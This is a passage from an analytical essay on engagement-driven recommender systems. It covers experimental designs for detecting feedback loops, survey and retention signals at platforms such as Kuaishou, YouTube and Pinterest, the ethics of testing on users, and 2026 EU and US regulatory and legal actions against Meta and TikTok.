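| Retrained | Responses of its own users to the items it shows them |
| Frozen | Nothing, although it still reads each user's latest history |
| Independent | Responses of a separate group of users to randomly chosen items |

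The frozen version alone would not be a fair control because it would go out of date, as a frozen holdout does. The independent version would stay current without learning from its own recommendations, like the control Krauth and colleagues used in simulation. If its feeds stayed more varied than those of the retrained version, and the two training sets were about the same size, the feedback loop would be the likely cause.

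Even then, the comparison would measure the net effect of the loop, combining its harms and benefits. Training on responses to the model's own choices improved most results at Kuaishou, and the independent version would learn from most random videos only that people skip them. A company needs to know the net effect to decide how to train its model.

The versions would have to keep their data separate to avoid symbiosis bias. Each would also need several separately trained copies of its model. Otherwise, the company could mistake the chance drift that Si found between identical models for an effect of retraining.

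To test whether the system changes people, the company could show everyone the same few randomly chosen items at the start and again after six months. If the retrained group had become keener on shouting clips than the other two groups, even among the random items, the difference would lie in the people rather than in what their feeds offered. In a final phase, the company could give all users the same model to see whether the difference lasts, as the habit of following certain accounts did on X.

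Before the test began, the company would also have to ask people what they wanted. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is engaging if people would choose it in advance, and addictive if they would rather not have it but use it when it is available. Participants could state at the start how much time they want to spend and on what, then say at the end whether they would choose the same version again. A rise in viewing that people had neither planned nor wanted to repeat would be much better evidence of captured attention than the rise alone.

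Such a test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two equal groups, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between users. If $\sigma$ equals the average time spent, detecting a change of 0.467%, the gain in Kuaishou's main test, takes about 730,000 people per group. Data on each person's earlier use would reduce that number, while drift between models would increase it. No browser-extension study comes near this scale, but the Indian platform in Kalra's experiment assigned 8 million users, and people on its random feed produced the kind of data that an independent version would need.

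Outside researchers could run a smaller version. A browser extension could reorder each participant's feed with the researchers' own model, retrained every night for half the participants and frozen for the rest. The extension could choose only among posts the platform had already selected, and a study with a few thousand participants would detect only large effects.

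## Survey answers and other signals besides engagement

Platforms can ask people what they think of the items they see and train the ranking model on the answers as well as on clicks and watch time. If viewers say clips of people shouting leave them dissatisfied, the model may learn to rank such clips lower even though people watch them to the end. Whether that eases the pressure on people's attention depends on how much weight the company gives the answers and how it then measures success.

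A recommender judged only by its users' behaviour can appear to succeed when it has failed. Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022), in *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, analysed a film recommender whose users choose for reasons that the system doesn't record. They showed mathematically that the system can do no better than random recommendation while its own measure indicates success.

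Surveying real users can also change which model looks best. Sun, Wu and colleagues, in *What Are We Optimizing For?*, surveyed users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by academics. They trained four deep-learning models from a public accuracy leaderboard, along with two older methods, on three years of the site's ratings. Each respondent judged four lists of twelve films, three from deep-learning models and one from an older method. The researchers got 445 replies, from 14% of the people their emails reached.

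On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.50 for SVD, an older matrix-factorisation method, and 3.46 for the best deep-learning model, a difference that was not significant. The other three deep-learning models scored between 3.12 and 3.14. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the deep-learning models satisfied users less than classic methods did, but their other classic method scored only 3.16. They also didn't tune the deep-learning models for the new data. The survey is therefore weak evidence against deep learning, but it suggests that a high rank on an accuracy leaderboard doesn't guarantee satisfied users.

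### From a few answers to everyone's ranking

A service can't ask about every item, so it asks about a small sample and trains a model to predict the answer from what it knows of the user and the item. It can then add the predicted answer to the score of every candidate:

$$S' = S + w_s\,p_s$$

Here $S$ is the score based on engagement, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user would call the item satisfying, and $w_s$ is a weight. In the earlier example, the bicycle-repair lesson scored 0.55 and the shouting clip 0.57. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of such viewers would be satisfied with the lesson and 50% with the clip. With a weight of 0.5, the lesson scores 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 and the clip 0.57 + 0.25 = 0.82, so the lesson now ranks first, as it would with any weight above 0.1.

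For years, YouTube has ranked videos partly by predicted survey answers. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), in 2019 YouTube's engineers described a neural network that predicts survey responses, and in 2021 the company said that it predicts potential answers for all users. The paper reports on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items.

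One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. If 60% of answers are "satisfied", well-calibrated predictions of that quality would mostly lie between 50% and 70%. The 20-point gap in the example would then be larger than most. A company can compensate by giving the predictions more weight, but that also magnifies their errors. The correlation may understate how well the model captures opinions, because people don't always answer consistently. Even a weak signal can change what a feed tends to show when it affects millions of rankings.

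### A questionnaire inside the training loop

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a newer method from Kuaishou that trains the ranking model on survey answers as they arrive. A one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears on about 0.5% of video views, and people tap on fewer than 2% of them. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watched 300 videos a day would answer less than once a month on average.

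In ordinary training, so few answers would have hardly any influence, because the same parameters must also fit thousands of behavioural responses for each answer. The engineers therefore gave the answers a small network of their own. The main model uses this network's output, but training on behaviour can't overwrite its parameters. The total penalty has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}$$

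$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}$ trains the small network to score videos people called satisfying above videos they did not. If it scores the satisfying video in a pair 0.4 and the other 0.6, the penalty is about 0.80; with the scores reversed, it is about 0.60. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}$ pushes the main model towards the same order, a little harder where the main model lags behind the small network. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the answers count. After training, the app ranks videos by the main model's score alone.

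The engineers tested the method for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of a short-video service.

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| App stay time | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

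People reported slightly more satisfaction, but they also spent more time in the app. The gain in stay time is close to the 0.467% that OneRec-V2 achieved in Kuaishou's main app with a reward based mostly on watch time. The engineers see the extra engagement as a sign of lasting value, and it may be, since people watch more of what they like. But this test provides no evidence that training on survey answers reduces the time people spend on a service. A useful comparison would be with a version that raised stay time equally without using the answers. If satisfaction rose as much in that version, the questionnaire would have added little.

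The timing of the question also affects the results. The question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave sooner are never asked. Suppose 100 people start each of two videos, and everyone who stays long enough answers. For the first video, 40 stay and 30 of them are satisfied, a score of 75%. For the second, 90 stay and 60 of them are satisfied, a score of 67%. The first video scores higher, although it satisfied half as many people. The behavioural part of the training can correct for this, because it counts early exits against a video.

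The engineers checked the questionnaire by comparing answers with behaviour. People watched and reacted more than usual when they said they were satisfied and less when they said they weren't, which suggests that they answer seriously. The answers are useful when they differ from behaviour, because otherwise behaviour alone would be enough. Meta (2022) gives an example from Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, where some people like a post and then ask for less of the same, perhaps because they have seen enough.

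### What platforms have learned from other signals

Besides engagement, platforms use survey answers, quality scores from paid raters or from models trained on the raters' judgements, and user controls such as "see less" buttons. Cunningham and colleagues describe what the workshop participants believed about these signals and give public evidence for each belief, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

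| Proposition | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement raises retention above that of a chronological feed | Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day |
| Longer and more deliberate responses say more about retention | In 2012 YouTube added watch time to clicks as a goal; clicks fell at first, but retention later rose |
| Giving weight to quality often raises long-run retention | Tests at Facebook and YouTube reversed direction after months or years |
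| Ranking by survey answers helps retention | No clear public evidence, though several platforms reported such a link |
| Few people use controls | Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on |
| Ranking changes rarely move well-being or polarisation measurably | Effects are typically below 0.05 standard deviations |

The share of people with hidden like counts reflects the default setting as much as what people want. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% of people left them hidden. An option that almost nobody turns on may therefore still suit many people.

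There is better evidence that these signals change what a feed contains. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Later, the company trained a model to predict dislikes from small negative signals, such as a tap on the X that hides a post. Using it in ranking cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10% and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%. In 2021 Facebook also stopped promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares. Political posts are also where Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Twitter failed to match users' stated preferences.

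Many participants had found that lower-quality posts attract more engagement, especially in politics and health. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a ranked feed can create this pattern by itself. Suppose a catalogue has equal numbers of posts that are engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, and dull and bad. Quality and engagement are unrelated in this catalogue. If the feed drops only the posts that are both dull and bad, every bad post left in it is engaging, but only half the good ones are. An analyst who studied the feed would wrongly conclude that bad posts are more engaging. Participants still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict between quality and engagement. Most of their evidence is private, so outsiders can't check how well it accounts for this problem.

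### Predicted answers as a new target

Once a company ranks by predicted survey answers, training can favor videos whose predicted answers are better than their real ones. Suppose people who save a video usually say they are satisfied, so the model predicts satisfaction largely from saves. If a creator begs viewers to save a clip "before it disappears," the model will predict high satisfaction even if most viewers find the clip worthless. New answers would eventually correct the mistake, but at Kuaishou's rate a clip with 50,000 views would have fewer than five.

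Some systems don't use survey answers. Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Surveys Without Questions*, inferred satisfaction ratings from people's clicks on a company's website, without training on any survey data. These ratings predicted purchases better than customers' survey answers did, but a measure that predicts purchases well may be a poor guide to whether customers are glad they bought something. The reward in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) is a weighted sum of viewing time, likes, shares and similar behaviour. The engineers set the weights by how each behaviour relates to later time in the app. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists a prediction of how likely someone is to "want to receive this notification", based on signals such as how many notifications of that type they have clicked.

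Users' answers depend on the question. Workshop participants said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different responses, and that people asked for a rating out of five mostly choose 4 or 5. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Platforms also try different wordings until the answers correlate with measures of quality they already have. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with misinformation. If so, the survey made users appear to back a policy that staff had already decided on, although users may well have agreed with it.

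People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. If users who are tired of an app ignore its surveys, the average answer will improve as more people tire of it. A company could look for such problems by asking a random group of users a different question, following up with those who ignore it, and keeping the group's answers out of training. Even if everyone answered honestly, their answers would reflect their current tastes, including any that the recommender has changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore penalised changes in preference separately.

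### Return visits instead of session length

Someone who regrets staying up late scrolling may still open the app the next day, but perhaps won't keep coming back for months. Several companies therefore try to predict whether people will return. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system by Maystre and co-workers that predicts the number of days, out of the next 60, on which a listener will return to a particular podcast, album or playlist. The system increased engagement with the app in repeated A/B tests. A return to one show is better evidence of value than a return to an app, because the listener has probably chosen the show.

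In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of retention at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked what distinguished the 4% who became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

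Which behaviors looked like good signs depended on whether the analysis adjusted for how much a person had seen. Suppose someone normally sees 100 Pins and clicks on 10, but one day sees 300 and clicks on 15. The number of clicks is unusually high, but the click rate has halved. Clicks and light browsing across many topics looked like good signs when measured by volume, but were bad signs when measured as a rate. Saves and deeper exploration from one Pin to related ones were good signs by either measure.

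Pinterest therefore rewards a recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, counting later ones for less:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the action at step $i$, $n$ is the number of steps left in the session, and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If a save has a value of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, saves at the first and fourth steps give a total of 1 + 0.73 = 1.73. Pins that people open and quickly abandon get a separate negative reward.

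This reward favours deliberate acts over time spent, but longer sessions give people more chances to earn it. Pinterest also uses session length to justify the reward. Deeper actions came before longer sessions, and people whose sessions exceeded five minutes returned about 2.2 hours sooner at the median than people with shorter sessions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Someone with a free afternoon may browse for longer and come back sooner whatever Pinterest recommends. They report that live tests improved engagement and retention, but both would also improve if the recommendations had become more habit-forming.

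Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulse from value by the timing of return visits. Their model builds on the impulsive and reflective selves of Kleinberg and colleagues. At any moment $t$, a person's rate of visits is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\Big[a_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + a_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is the basic rate and the sum runs over earlier sessions at times $t'$. Each session directly triggers $a_1$ extra visits through impulse and $a_2$ through value, on average. The impulsive effect fades faster, so $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$.

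Suppose $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ per day, with $a_1 = 0.4$ and $a_2 = 0.1$ for a moreish session and $a_1 = 0.1$ and $a_2 = 0.4$ for a useful one. Each session triggers half an extra visit on average, so counting return visits can't distinguish them, although their effects on the visit rate differ in timing.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, moreish | Extra visits per day, useful |
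|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a company can recover both parts for each person from enough visits and then rank only by value. In simulations, this gave users much more value than ranking by engagement. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the researchers grouped their visits into samples of 1,000 sessions, which would take someone who opens an app ten times a day 100 days to produce. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

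The proof applies only if what people see in a session doesn't depend on when they visited before. A recommender that keeps adapting to a user's activity breaks this condition, so the feedback loop undermines a method meant to correct for one of the loop's own effects.

A more serious problem is that the mathematics only separates fast effects from slow ones, and equating the slow ones with value is an assumption. Habits can also change slowly. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their use of the apps, and those people were still using them less several weeks after the payments stopped. The model would probably count part of such a lasting habit as value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, but that is where a platform would most need to distinguish habit from value.

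### Does the need to keep users discipline platforms?

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that companies don't need elaborate measures of value, because users who feel badly served will leave. Some evidence supports them. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures raise retention, which gives companies a commercial reason to use them. At Facebook, sending only relevant notifications eventually increased time spent. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram could send far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement by choosing those with the largest effect on what people did, instead of relying on a model that predicted clicks.

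However, the Facebook change increased time spent, which was the company's own measure of success, so it gives no reason to expect a company to accept less use in the long run. Ranking by predicted engagement also raised retention for months or years in the platforms' comparisons with chronological feeds, but it could have done so by making the services harder to give up.

Retention figures do not reveal overuse by people who still value an app, because these people have good reason to keep coming back. Many of the participants who limited their own use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment probably still valued the apps they limited. A count of daily users does not distinguish someone who wanted to stay twenty minutes but stayed forty from someone who wanted to stay forty.

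Retention also has less influence on everyday decisions than on company goals. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish company goals, team goals tested with a holdout over six to twelve months, the measures used to decide on a launch after one or two weeks, and the weights in the ranking formula. A company can have lasting retention as a goal and still approve most changes based on short-run engagement.

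Surveys of overall satisfaction are hard to use for launch decisions because ranking changes have such small effects on the answers. Facebook's 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interactions", a major change to its ranking, raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. If 30% of people had given that answer before, the share would have risen to 30.15%, and a test would need about 1.5 million answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Platforms record engagement for every user, so a small gain in time spent is much easier to detect than a small loss of satisfaction.

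Averages can also miss harm to a minority. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and diet videos that are harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Users harmed this way may keep using the app, and even if they left, total retention would barely change. One proposed change to YouTube's recommender therefore aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of the average amount across all users.

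## Internal documents, court cases and the ethics of testing on users

Many of the leaked Facebook files that researchers cite came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied them before leaving the company in 2021. Such files can show what staff intended and knew, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because somebody picked them to make a case. If a company's researchers wrote 1,000 memos and 50 contained warnings, a plaintiff's lawyers might show a jury 40 of those 50 and none of the rest. The 40 would prove that staff knew of a problem, but the jurors would not know that 95% of the memos contained no warning.

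Staff also write memos to win arguments with colleagues, so an alarming memo may be exaggerated. A company whose research has ended up in court has a reason to do less of it.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their friends' emotions would affect what they wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University.

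Two experiments ran side by side. One hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and the other hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden when the user opened the feed. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

| Change from the control group, as a share of all words written | Positive words | Negative words |
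|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The largest of these effects was one fewer positive word per thousand, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even effects this small add up across so many users.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of posts people see affects what they write, and so affects the data a recommender later learns from. It is weaker evidence about mood, since someone whose friends are all posting sad news may hold back a joke without feeling sadder. It also provides little evidence about whether a recommender would learn to exploit the effect, because researchers chose which posts to hide and no system was rewarded for the result.

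The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal, PNAS, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* but did not retract the paper. The editors accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the US federal rules on human research, but they were concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

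Kramer wrote in a public post that the company had worried friends' negativity might drive people away from Facebook. He added that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused.

Defenders of the experiment asked why anyone should mind when Facebook adjusts the feed all the time anyway. One answer is that hiding a friend's good news to see whether the reader turns gloomier is different from hiding it because the reader probably won't care. But this is an objection to the test's purpose, and it would apply equally if Facebook had hidden good news from everyone, without a control group.

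### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that such exchanges are better for people than passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the internal history of the change in a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* According to the documents they obtained, staff had watched comments, likes and reshares decline during 2017 and hoped the change would reverse this. The desire to reverse the decline and the desire to make the platform healthier may both have been real, but the public had heard only about the second.

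An early version of the new formula gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Suppose 20% of viewers would like a wedding photo and 1% would comment on it, while 5% would like a political jibe and 4% would comment on it. The photo scores higher if likes and comments count equally, by 0.21 to 0.09, but the new weights put the jibe ahead by 1.25 to 0.50.

Facebook's researchers later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the change had led them to post more negative content. One party's team in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. If that is right, the ranking changed what people published as well as what they saw, an effect that an ordinary A/B test largely misses. However, politicians have an obvious interest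 in blaming Facebook for their tone.

Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking system, that it had teams working to limit the damage, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The last point is true, but the change could still have made posts angrier. The company could also have cited its surveys, in which slightly more people reported the highest satisfaction after the change.

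The documents on Facebook's "angry" reaction give a cleaner test. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, described them in the *Washington Post* in 2021. In 2017, Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes, and a staff member soon warned that this could favour abusive posts and clickbait. The company reduced the weight of "angry" in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active on Facebook. The company could therefore have made the change years earlier without losing the activity it was measuring.

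### When the software chooses the experiment

In the emotion experiment, people chose a hypothesis, two treatments and an end date. A recommender that explores has none of these, because it keeps choosing what to try next without anyone deciding to run a study.

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation. They argue that it carries its own risks, which had received too little attention, and ask how such systems are designed, how they affect users and why some common safeguards may not work on them. They are mainly concerned with infrastructure that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare, but their questions also apply to feeds.

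An ethics board would struggle to protect users because it could approve the general rule for exploration, but not each choice. If a service has 400 million daily users who each watch 100 videos, and 1% of those videos are exploratory, the software makes 400 million exploratory choices a day. A rule that looks harmless might still lead the app to try a dieting clip on someone recovering from an eating disorder, because it has no information about the illness and little data on how this person responds to dieting clips.

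Exploration also tends to burden some users more than others. A system that explores where its predictions are least certain will experiment most on new users and people with unusual tastes.

But stopping exploration would not solve the ethical problem, because the cyclist would then never see the bicycle-repair lesson. That would also leave them worse off, even though nobody had experimented on them.

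### Do people object to the test or to what it contains?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument. In its 16 studies, the 5,873 participants often approved of giving everyone policy A, or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of assigning people at random to find out which is better. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and could print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. Participants objected more to a trial comparing the two options than to the director simply choosing either one.

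If this is right, public anger about an experiment is weak evidence that the experiment did harm. A company that changes everyone's feed without testing the change first also acts without users' consent, and it learns less than it would from an experiment. In a lecture on these findings, Meyer (2019) went further and said that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

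Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed Meyer and colleagues' finding. They had concluded from their own studies that people don't dislike a company's experiment more than its worst condition. They also argued that Meyer and colleagues had made a statistical mistake, and that correcting it removed the effect in all seven of the nine scenarios that they tested.

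The people who object to policy A may not be the same people who object to policy B. If 30% of people dislike A and a different 30% dislike B, each policy has 70% support. But 60% of people have a reason to object to an experiment that gives some people A and others B, so it would be twice as unpopular as either policy even if nobody minded randomisation.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered this criticism by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. In five new studies with 1,955 participants, they found that many people disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies. Some aversion to experiments themselves therefore does seem to exist, though it is probably smaller than the 2019 averages implied.

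Meyer's argument gives less clear support to a company that tests feeds. It applies to pairs of policies that are each acceptable, and many people would not accept a feed that hides friends' good news. A feed trial scored on engagement also has a different aim from the hospital's trial, which would benefit patients by finding the checklist that prevents more infections. The feed trial finds the version that people use more, and if that version is harder to put down, the harm comes after the trial, when everybody gets it. If platforms have a duty to learn how their actions affect people, a test that measures only engagement doesn't fulfil it.

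### What users could agree to

Asking users for permission before every test would be impractical. According to Thomke (2020), in *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*, companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon each run more than 10,000 online experiments a year. If each test at one of these companies included a random 1% of its users, the average user would be in about 100 a year, or two a week. Most would concern details such as the colour of a button, and people would soon agree to everything without reading the requests.

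A single agreement to the terms of service has the opposite problem of being too broad, because it covers both changing a button and hiding posts. As a middle option, a company could let people refuse particular parts of the process.

| What the user refuses | What the company would have to do | What would still affect the user |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to test versions | Keep the user on the standard version | Winning versions from tests on other people |
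| Exploration | Show only the items with the highest scores | Forecasts learned from other people's exploration |
| Training on their responses | Leave their records out of the training data | A model trained on everyone else |
| Personalised ranking | Rank items without using their history | Posts that other people write to suit the ranking |

No row includes a way for users to opt out of the loop entirely without leaving the service. People who refuse would also benefit from the participation of others. If their tastes differ from those of participants, the training data would represent them poorly, so a right to refuse would add a new kind of selection bias to the log.

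Asking users to consent to the purposes of testing may be more practical than asking them to consent to the procedure of each test. A company could promise to run no test that is meant to lower people's mood or make them stay longer than they intend, publish a register of its larger tests, and stop any test in which complaints or night-time use rise past a fixed limit. Users could then know what they were agreeing to without reading about 10,000 tests. The promise would mean little unless an outside body could check it, which would require a law or a court order.

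### The European Commission's three findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the main law on recommenders in Europe, requires platforms to describe the main factors that determine their recommendations. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, assess every year how their design may harm users' physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The Act doesn't forbid ranking by engagement, so a case against a feed depends on whether the company assessed the risks properly and did enough to reduce them.

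The Commission, which enforces these duties, issued three preliminary findings on the subject in 2026. In February, it objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

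The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) followed in July with much the same objections to Meta. Investigators also faulted Meta for disregarding how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Lawyers also criticised the announcement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argued that the legal basis was contestable and that the decision was easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

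The third finding concerns the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on November 6, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds that the Commission believes TikTok's algorithm weighs viewing time more heavily than users' explicit requests to see less of something. Someone who watches a video about weight loss to the end and then presses "not interested" may therefore get more such videos.

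The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomes the EU's case against TikTok as a sign that regulators want fundamental changes, and notes that its findings closely match those of two Amnesty International studies. Those studies documented how TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. They are evidence that this can happen, which is what a risk assessment should examine, but they don't estimate how many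 users it happens to.

None of the three findings is a final decision. The companies can inspect the files and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $11 billion. Both companies can also offer commitments, but a spokesperson said in September that the Commission had received nothing satisfactory enough to close the case, according to Eunews (2026).

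### Laws and trials in the United States

California and New York passed laws in 2024 against what they call addictive feeds. California's law, SB 976, restricts feeds that use information about a minor to choose or rank other users' posts, unless a parent agrees. New York's law is similar and takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

An industry group challenged the California law first, and a federal appeals court ruled that Meta would have to take part itself to contest how the restrictions apply to its services. Meta then sued the state in November 2025 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*).

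Individuals, school districts and governments have also filed thousands of lawsuits over harm, alleging that the companies knowingly set out to make children addicted. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have good reason to sue over how the platforms are designed instead.

In the first case to reach a verdict, in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

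The verdict is well known, but it is limited evidence about the effects of recommenders. A jury decides whether a company's carelessness harmed one person, not how a feed affects the average user. It also considers autoplay, notifications, endless scrolling and recommendations together, and its verdict doesn't estimate how much each contributed to any harm.

Later cases have produced settlements instead of findings. Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit* reports that the next two teenagers' cases ended in settlement or withdrawal, and that all the companies settled with a school district. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Snap was the only defendant still expected to face trial in the case that followed, as of the end of October 2026. It also mentions a $25 billion penalty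 that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta, though that case concerned data privacy and hate speech.

The largest case also ended without a finding. State attorneys general alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later, subject to court approval.

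The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from them, silence most notifications during school hours and offer them a feed that isn't personalised.

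Meta says the payment is about $18 billion over ten years (Meta, 2026). Roughly 30% of it depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Competition is a plausible reason for this condition, since users can switch platforms, as they did in the browser-extension experiment on toxic posts.

EPIC, a privacy group, points out that teenagers have to choose the non-personalised feed themselves unless a parent requires it. Few may do so, since very few people hid like counts when they had to switch that setting on.

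### Interface features and the training loop

Most of these measures would change the interface. Several also mention the recommender, but in different ways.

| Case | Changes to the interface | Changes to the recommender | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February finding | Disable endless scrolling over time, add screen breaks | "Adapt" it | Preliminary |
| Meta, July finding | Turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, add screen breaks | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Preliminary |
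| TikTok, November finding | Make controls easier to find and use | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit choices | Preliminary |
| US states against Meta | Time limits, night block, hidden likes, option to turn off autoplay | Offer minors a non-personalised feed | Settlement announced, no finding |
| Los Angeles verdict | None ordered by the jury | None ordered by the jury | Under appeal |
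| California's SB 976 | Limits on notifications | Parental consent for personalised feeds | Meta has sued |

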